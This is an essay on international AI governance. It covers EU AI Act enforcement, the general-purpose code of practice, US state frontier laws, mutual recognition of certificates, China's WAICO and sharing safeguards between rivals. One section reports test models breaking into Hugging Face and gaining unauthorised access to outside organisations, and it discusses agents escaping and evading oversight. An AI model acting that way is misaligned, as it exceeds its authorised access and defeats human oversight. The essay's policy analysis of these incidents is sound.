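The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global markets the Brussels effect. A company follows a foreign rule if complying costs less than leaving the market. It applies the rule everywhere if that is cheaper than making a second version.

Suppose a developer earns 30 a year in Europe. Complying with European rules there costs 4, and making a separate European version costs another 6. If following the rules worldwide would lose it 2 in sales elsewhere, it will sell one compliant product everywhere. If it would lose 10, it will make two versions, and people outside Europe will gain nothing from the rules. If it earned only 5 in Europe, it would do better to leave the European market.

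Apple switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, before a European rule on common chargers took effect. But when European law made it allow rival app stores in 2024, it at first did so only in the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes other American firms that made Europe-only versions of their services.

For AI, whether a safeguard spreads across borders should depend on what kind it is. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities once and guards one set of weights, wherever its customers live, so these measures should spread easily. Filters, warnings and labels may not, because the developer can switch them on or off by location.

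*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% have headquarters outside the EU, which the Foundation considers evidence of a Brussels effect. But only 13% of all the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those mention the Act. This means that only about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, are based outside the EU and mention the Act. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway, and a company can cite a law without changing its product.

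### Who signed the code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, even for free. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, or of smaller models that the Commission designates, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

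*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, points out that these duties are broadly worded. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that supplies the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company may decline to sign the code but still has to meet the duties.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025).

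Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* advises companies that don't sign to expect regulators and courts to judge them by the code too. Meta, which didn't sign, therefore has to show that its own approach is about as strong. No regulator could demand that of a company that ignored the Seoul commitments.

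### Changed documents, and perhaps changed models

In May 2026 OpenAI published a single safety document for both the European code and California's frontier AI law. The previous December, Anthropic had similarly said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that its new framework would serve for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample safety document for developers, draws mainly on the European code and less on the Californian law and companies' existing policies.

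The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Meta's inclusion suggests that legal requirements matter more than signing a voluntary code, though California's law may have influenced Meta as much as Europe's did.

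The code may also have recorded companies' existing practices more than it changed them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from Oxford, compared a draft of the code with documents from more than a dozen companies and found precedents for various measures. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its model. It describes American and European rules as developing together, with many of the same people involved. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the European code. The practice of defining frontier models by training computation came from President Biden's executive order of 2023.

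A law that only requires what careful companies already do can still be useful. Anthropic argues that California's law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies. The worry that they would do so is realistic, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had loosened voluntary promises by early 2026.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

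*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access, during an inspection, to a model's weights and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the provider turn off logs that would show what the inspectors did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market. The legal texts contradict him. Besides the urgent measures, *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell's point about models that remain available on the internet is stronger, because nobody can recall an open-weight model.

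Even before these powers took effect, the prospect of them may have helped persuade Anthropic to give the EU access to its Mythos model. The company agreed in June after months of requests, The Next Web reports. However, a shortage of staff could limit enforcement. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies.

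### Does the Act cover a model that has not left the laboratory?

The first serious test involves models that were not for sale. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Read literally, the Act exempts an unreleased model, whatever damage it does. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts acting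 in the real world.

One could also argue that the exemption no longer applies to an escaped agent because it is being tested in real-world conditions. But nobody planned these escapes, and a court might decide that real-world testing means a deliberate trial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the Commission some support because it covers certain internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight, but a company's policy cannot widen a statute.

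A broad exemption lets a developer keep its most capable model outside the Act by not releasing it. If the exemption is narrow, the Commission could supervise work inside American laboratories long before a product reaches Europe, and the US government would probably object.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its first requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Citing Bloomberg, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson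 said that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. Before the Commission can fine either company, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

### Voluntary in Washington, binding in California

The US executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government access to models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA in charge, while NIST, the parent body of the American AI institute, is only consulted. After Mythos showed how many software flaws a model could find, the White House considered requiring developers to prove models safe before release, but it settled on voluntary access.

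US states have gone further. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. Illinois has since passed a law that also requires outside evaluation. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a European fine could reach hundreds of millions.

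These laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them. American developers might then have no binding frontier rules at home, unless Congress replaced the state laws with federal requirements.

The state laws do not limit the pace of development either. In September 2026 their sponsors asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

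### One safety file for several regimes

Under each of the laws, a safety file covers which severe risks the developer considers, how it tests for them, what it does about them and how it protects the model. This comparison, based mainly on CSIS's analysis, shows how the details differ.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the main duties | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | The same | From 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
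| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | The same | These, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for a catastrophic risk | The same | Can include one death, a rights violation or serious environmental damage, for a serious incident |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
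| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | The same | Expected under the code, with exceptions |

Most of these differences are in how broadly the rules apply, so a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule in each row. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and include manipulation among the risks it assesses. It would still have to send separate incident reports, because an event that counts as serious in Europe may not in California.

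A framework can share a heading with others and still be weak on that risk. OpenAI's has detailed capability tiers for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The risks Anthropic listed when it announced its framework did not include manipulation.

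The difference in scope could be large. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen others with more than 10²⁵. By that count, the American laws would cover only models from OpenAI and xAI. But Anthropic also treats California's law as applying to it, so the estimates probably miss some large models.

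Secrecy could cause a true conflict between US and European rules. If US officials found a dangerous ability in a model and classified the finding, the developer might be unable to include it in a European risk report.

### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed another way to spread rules in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international AI organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforces them. It would certify countries instead of companies or models, and national regulators would go on supervising developers. Certified countries would ban imports of any product that uses AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries. The scheme would not cover military AI.

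This arrangement is easier for rivals to accept because a company's secrets stay with its own regulator. The international body could also stay small, because it would audit perhaps a few dozen regulators instead of every developer. Countries already face a similar system for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force lists those with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat their transactions with more suspicion. Pakistan passed a series of new laws while it was on the list from 2018 to 2022.

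The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. A ban on AI services and on products with a model built in would be more practical, but it would put less pressure on a country that exports mostly other goods.

The United States is a bigger problem because it has most of the world's AI computing power and would currently fail a standard that required binding national oversight. Other members would then have to give up American models or ignore their own rule. They might instead write a standard loose enough for the United States to pass, but certification would then mean little. The proposal therefore works best once the main AI powers have accepted a standard, when it could stop developers from moving to countries that have not.

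### How aviation checks the checkers

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's tests or certificates as if they were its own. It saves companies from repeating the same test in every market, but one careless certifier can let a dangerous product into every participating country.

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet international minimum standards. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits each country's safety oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration also rates foreign regulators, and its ratings have consequences much like those Trager and his co-authors want. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top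 rating in September 2023. Because the penalty was limited, it was easier to impose on a neighbour and major trading partner.

The United States and the European Union go further under a bilateral agreement, accepting much of each other's certification of aircraft designs. Each side can inspect the other's system and look more closely at unusual features. These checks did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing, and foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA. After the crashes, European regulators carried out their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. The certifier that others trusted most was the weak one, so an AI scheme should not exempt its leading member from checks.

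### What the Common Criteria recognise

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. About 30 countries, including India, Malaysia, Qatar and Türkiye, belong to the arrangement for recognising certificates, so it does not depend on shared democratic values. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them.

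A private laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. Before other members accept a new national body's certificates, their experts watch it handle real products. They reassess the body about every five years. Members may refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds.

Since 2014, members have had to recognise only fairly basic evaluations and those that follow a detailed test profile the members wrote together. Before then, they also had to recognise more demanding ones. The narrower rule makes results easier to compare, but governments that want deeper tests have to arrange them themselves or through smaller groups.

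Certification can also be slow. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 but did not receive a certificate for it until October 2002. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Certification did not mean that the software was free of flaws, but a hurried buyer could easily have thought it did.

### What an AI version would need

Suppose five countries accept one another's AI certificates. Four of their certifiers catch 95% of dangerous models, and the fifth catches only 60%. If developers choose where to apply, those with something to hide will go to the fifth, and 40% of dangerous models will pass. If the members assign certifiers by lot, the share that passes falls to 12%. If two certifiers chosen by lot must both approve each model, it falls to about 1%. This last figure assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, so the second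 should use at least some test questions of its own.

Frontier AI is easier to check than aviation and security products in one respect, because there are few models. Even the European threshold covers only about 18 models on Epoch AI's count. Two institutes could test each one instead of relying on spot checks.

A certificate would also have to identify exactly what the certifier tested. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether a company had swapped the model, and the certificate should also list the filters and tools. The certificate should lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it significant new powers. Open-weight models need a separate test of what happens after users remove the protections.

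Aviation regulators learn from independent investigations of crashes. AI certifiers would need similar investigations of incidents, led by investigators with the power to examine the developer's logs and say publicly if a certifier missed something. Members of the agreement would also need the right to suspend recognition of one certifier without ending the agreement.

The institutes' network is not ready for this, because its members have only begun to agree on how to run comparable tests. They could start by accepting one another's test reports on a single danger, such as hacking, while each government still decides whether to allow a model. That would save developers some duplicate testing without requiring countries to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

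### Cost, capture and enforcement

Opponents of such rules worry about cost, especially for small developers. The American laws avoid most of this cost by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million, but they may not cover a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Europe's power to designate individual models addresses that problem better. For large developers, a shared safety file and mutual recognition would cut costs by removing duplicate work.

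Industry influence is harder to deal with. CSIS found that the same few developers advised regulators on all the frameworks it compared. After a fight with industry, Californian proposals no longer required developers to be able to shut down their models, and California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluation. Legislators need the companies' knowledge, but they can get it without letting the companies choose their own examiners. Illinois kept outside evaluation, so such a rule can survive lobbying. Governments could also pay evaluators from a fee charged to developers, so that evaluators would not lose business by failing a developer's model.

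Formal standards often take years to write, and the models they describe may be out of use by then. The European approach reduces this problem by putting general duties in the law and details in a code that is easier to revise. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations can still become outdated quickly, since a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model with less computation. Certifiers should therefore be able to add a test as soon as they learn of a new danger, and members could review the common minimum once a year.

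A country can copy a rule without enforcing it. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. A grace period gives companies time to adapt, and Europe had one too, but a developer that expects no penalty may do little more than write the required document. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers to help it find out what developers do in practice, and it can compare their reports with what inspectors see.

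Enforcement against a foreign company can also provoke retaliation from its government. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The Commission may hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic if European carmakers could face tariffs as a result. If Britain, Japan and Canada had similar rules and acted on the same evidence, Washington would find it harder to single out Europe, and a developer that withdrew to avoid the rules would lose several markets instead of one.

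## What happens to the states left outside?

A coalition of democracies would leave out China, Russia and about half of the world's countries. Its supporters expect outsiders to fall behind and eventually accept its terms, while its critics expect them to develop AI faster and more secretly. Some outsiders have already organised through the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has 38 founding members and no political test for joining. But several of its members also take part in Western-led efforts, so states have not split into two fully separate blocs.

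### How a lead could buy time

A longer lead would give Amodei's coalition more time to test dangerous models without falling behind. If the coalition were 12 months ahead of its closest rival and spent six of those months testing a model, it would still be six months ahead when it released the model. With a lead of only two months, the same tests would let the rival overtake it.

A lead might also help in negotiations, because a government that expects to lose the race gives up less by accepting limits. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on such weapons. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in late 1983, returned to negotiations in 1985 and agreed in 1987 to a treaty that eliminated such missiles on both sides. Bargaining from strength succeeded here, but the treaty came after years of dangerous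 tension and owed a lot to a new Soviet leader.

Some people go further and want their country to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose this, reconstruct the argument that the first state with AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate all the others, so it matters greatly whether that state is a democracy. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would also slow their work. That last point fits badly with the case for a coalition, because a long lead wouldn't improve safety much if extra months do little for it.

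### How exclusion could use up the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Tests can show that a developer's AI is about to exceed what it can handle safely, but this is of little use if the developer cannot slow down. Without the blocking powers that Amodei proposes, members of his coalition would have a lead but no duty to use it to make AI safer.

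Exclusion may also frighten the states left outside. A state that expects a rival to gain decisive power has a reason to attack first, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that AI could help locate an enemy's missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might keep them ready to launch at shorter notice.

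It is also unclear whether the lead would last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures are from early 2025, but Chinese developers have remained close. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of public models, behind two from Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The ranking leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released, but a rival could steal those. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced states.

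Chip controls can slow China's AI progress, but the fear they provoke can speed it up. Suppose China needs 12 months to match today's best American model. Controls that cut its rate of progress by a third would stretch this to 18 months. If they also alarmed the Chinese government into spending enough to speed up progress by half, the time would fall back to 12 months. Nobody has measured either effect well. Chinese developers have stayed near the frontier with about a fifth of the American computing power, so the controls did not make them give up, though the gap might be smaller without the controls.

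### Can a coalition check countries that have no seat?

Jordan Ryan responded to Amodei's essay within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models but thinks the international half of the plan is weak. The gravest risks cross borders, so inspectors need access wherever those risks arise, including in countries the coalition does not trust. Those countries are unlikely to admit inspectors under rules they did not help write.

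Ryan also objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits. Many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, so they are among the most exposed. He wants them to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body, wider than any one coalition, that would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

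Defenders of a coalition can reply that including a country in an agreement does not guarantee access to its laboratories, as Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention showed. Ryan acknowledges that verification is hard, noting that talks on inspections for that convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. This is sensible advice, but it does not address what governments should do until reliable inspections exist. A smaller group could at least test its own members' models in the meantime.

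The nuclear precedent only partly supports Ryan's argument. He is right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. But the treaty grew out of drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves, and it let five states keep their weapons. Two of the five, France and China, did not join until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. So the two main rivals had to be involved from the start, but not every nuclear power did.

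Amodei addresses legitimacy by proposing that the coalition gradually admit countries that meet its standards. But a country that joins late accepts rules it might have changed had it helped negotiate them. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons obtained a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept that promise poorly, but the other states have been able to cite it ever since.

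A more immediate problem for Ryan's certifying body is that, for now, it would have to operate without the United States, which rejects new global controls on AI.

### China's organisation and its members

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Chinese spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding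 members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

WAICO's members include autocracies such as Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also Brazil and South Africa, which Freedom House rates Free. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 states that had joined by August and cites a Chinese estimate that they contain nearly half of the world's people. National population figures add up to closer to two fifths. No European Union member had joined, and neither had India, Japan or the United States.

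WAICO's council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. The organisation's three priorities are to build members' AI skills and capacity, match countries that need technology with suppliers, and support the United Nations' work on AI. Its stated aims include reducing risks, but none of its priorities is to test frontier models or agree on when to stop developing them.

Guey and colleagues examined the plans for WAICO in June, looking for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They found only one of the five. The July agreement filled some of these gaps, but Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or specific projects. She thought it mostly brought together what China was already doing with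 individual countries.

China can offer these countries training and cheap, popular open-weight models. It has outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through regional groups, and Chatham House notes that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models almost a billion times. Access may not be guaranteed, though, because Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download their models' weights. A restriction would stop WAICO's members from getting future models, much as the American order in June cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Members could still use copies they had already downloaded.

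The CEIAS experts disagree about what WAICO will do to AI rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, expects it to make state control of information seem normal. Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread through models and infrastructure more than through documents. She adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing. Such testing could help more than another promise from developers that are already careful, although users can strip many safeguards from open-weight models.

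China published a forerunner of the plan for WAICO in 2023 and proposed the organisation itself in July 2025, five months before the first countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration and almost a year before Amodei published his essay. WAICO is therefore not proof that a democratic coalition provokes a rival one, though the chip controls and China's absence from the network of AI institutes may have contributed to its creation. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as a case in which a dissatisfied state builds a new institution to challenge existing ones. Countries that a democratic coalition rejects now have WAICO as an alternative.

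### Kazakhstan joins both

Of the 25 signatories of Pax Silica, only Kazakhstan also belongs to WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its AI minister signed Pax Silica in Washington three weeks before the WAICO ceremony in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers use NVIDIA chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. The government also plans a $10 billion data centre with 100,000 processors, using NVIDIA's technology. The country's two main Kazakh-language models are based on Meta's published weights. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure.

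President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Membership of both groups is insurance for a country that cannot make the technology. It also gives Kazakhstan a say in both sets of rules, although it is likely to have little influence over either superpower.

Kenya has a different set of ties to both groups. It belongs to WAICO and to NAAIMES, the network of AI institutes, and its leader signed September's Call for Control, as did the leaders of Kazakhstan and South Africa. Such countries may be a risk to American technology, but they could also pass incident reports and testing methods between groups that do not talk to each other. If the State Department enforced its draft rule against "duplicative initiatives", Kazakhstan might have to choose between the two groups, and one of the few links between them would disappear.

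### What Chinese authors say about blocs

Chinese authors mostly object to blocs because they think exclusion weakens everyone's response to shared risks. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives the fullest account. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and most of the contributors were Chinese. They argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may erode the technological lead of the countries that impose them. They also argue that the controls encourage zero-sum thinking, which leaves other countries less able and less willing to take part in safety work. They want a system centred on the United Nations.

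According to a summary in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute sees two paths for governing AI. One is multilateral, open-source and led by China, while the other relies on American export controls and closed technology blocs.

The people making this argument have an interest in the outcome. Contributors to the World Internet Conference report include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, which would benefit from easier access to American chips. China also uses export controls itself, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Caster points out that a system centred on the United Nations suits China's government, which prefers talks among states to forums that include campaigners and companies. Still, the argument about willingness is plausible, because a laboratory that cannot legally buy a country's chips has little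 reason to tell that country's government about an accident.

### Starting with the United States and China

Another plan relies on cooperation between the United States and China, which a coalition of democracies would set against each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

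The draft agreement works through limits on training, chips and research:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Members find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
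- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as technical checks.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union's strictest rules for general-purpose models begin. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the computation the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

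Scher and colleagues argue that a halt by the United States and China alone would not be enough. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Their proposed coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could impose sanctions on those that refused and, if necessary, disrupt their superintelligence projects.

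Other democracies would have an important job but little guaranteed power. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could later admit countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have such leverage because tracking new chips depends on the few places that make the chips and the machines used to produce them. They could demand a seat before agreeing to help. Taiwan has even more leverage, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a member. Canada and Norway would have to open their data centres to inspection without a vote on the limits. Ryan's complaint about legitimacy would apply here too, with two governments in charge instead of a group of democracies.

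The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the nuclear test ban of 1963, and more than 100 countries had signed it by the end of the year. But France and China, the other states that most wanted a nuclear arsenal, refused, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An AI agreement led by the superpowers might likewise attract most countries quickly, but not the next one able to build a dangerous model.

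Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, hold back useful AI, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will does not exist yet, and Trump's rejection of safety work with China in September 2026 supports this. Democracies could still develop ways to locate chips and check their use in the meantime. These methods would also help a coalition monitor its own members.

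### Locks on a rival's weapons

Governments have sometimes helped an enemy handle dangerous technology more safely. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar controls, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. That December, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it. He did not reveal the details of how the locks worked.

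In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of these exchanges, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the nature of the technology affects whether rivals can share it. They can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex system requires long contact between specialists, who must trust one another and avoid giving away other secrets. Such contact is fragile, as American and Chinese nuclear laboratories found when they worked together on protecting nuclear materials in the 1990s, until accusations of Chinese spying ended the programme.

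A recipient also has to trust the safeguard. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons but withheld locks for the weapons themselves, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks could contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. Safer weapons can also lead a country to deploy more of them or keep them closer to a border, an effect known as risk compensation.

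### A test for sharing AI safeguards

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It considers whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the chance to do harm. Methods for verifying agreements and shared protocols for handling AI safely seem the most suitable areas for cooperation. Safety research is not always harmless. A better way to make models follow instructions, for instance, could also produce a better military planner.

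A democracy can use three questions to decide whether to share a safeguard with a rival. Would sharing it reveal how to build a more capable model, or how capable the next one is? Would it expose weaknesses that the rival could attack? Would it mainly reduce accidents, which neither side wants? The table applies these questions to safeguards that a democracy might offer China.

| Safeguard | Reveals capability? | Exposes weaknesses? | Mainly reduces accidents? | What to share |
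|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact point and common incident form | Very little | Only if reports include technical details | Yes | The channel, the form and prompt warnings |
| Shutdown procedure for agents | Very little | Yes, if it describes a company's own controls | Yes | The general design and lessons from failures |
| Method for checking how chips are used | Little, if it hides the model and data | Possibly, because each side will look for ways to cheat | No, it supports agreements | Joint research on the method |
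| Filter against help with biological weapons | Little | Yes, if attackers can study the exact filter | No, it mainly prevents misuse | The published method, without dangerous prompts |
| Test questions on weapons or hacking | Sometimes | Yes | No | Summary results and general methods |
| New jailbreak for a rival's model | Little | Yes, in the rival's model | No | The details, privately, with that model's developer |

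The first two rows are the easiest cases and resemble the nuclear lock. Americans would be safer if a Chinese laboratory could reliably shut down an agent that had escaped into foreign networks, and vice versa. A government could publish such procedures without deciding whether China belongs in a coalition.

The filter fails the third question, but refusing to share it could be a mistake, because attackers can switch to any capable model that lacks one. For this kind of misuse, the test should also cover how much harm the rival's unprotected model could do. That might justify sharing more than the table suggests. For example, biologists from both countries could compare which kinds of request their filters should block.

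Whether to share security measures for model weights is harder to judge. Better protection for Chinese models would keep them from criminals, but it would also keep out Western intelligence agencies, which might want to know how close China is to a dangerous capability. A government could share basic standards for stopping ordinary thieves and withhold its strongest defences.

The form of the offer also affects whether it is accepted. A Chinese developer would probably distrust a filter that arrived as finished American software, much as Pakistan distrusted American locks. The developer could instead build its own filter from a published method and test it with Chinese experts, so no American would need to see the model.
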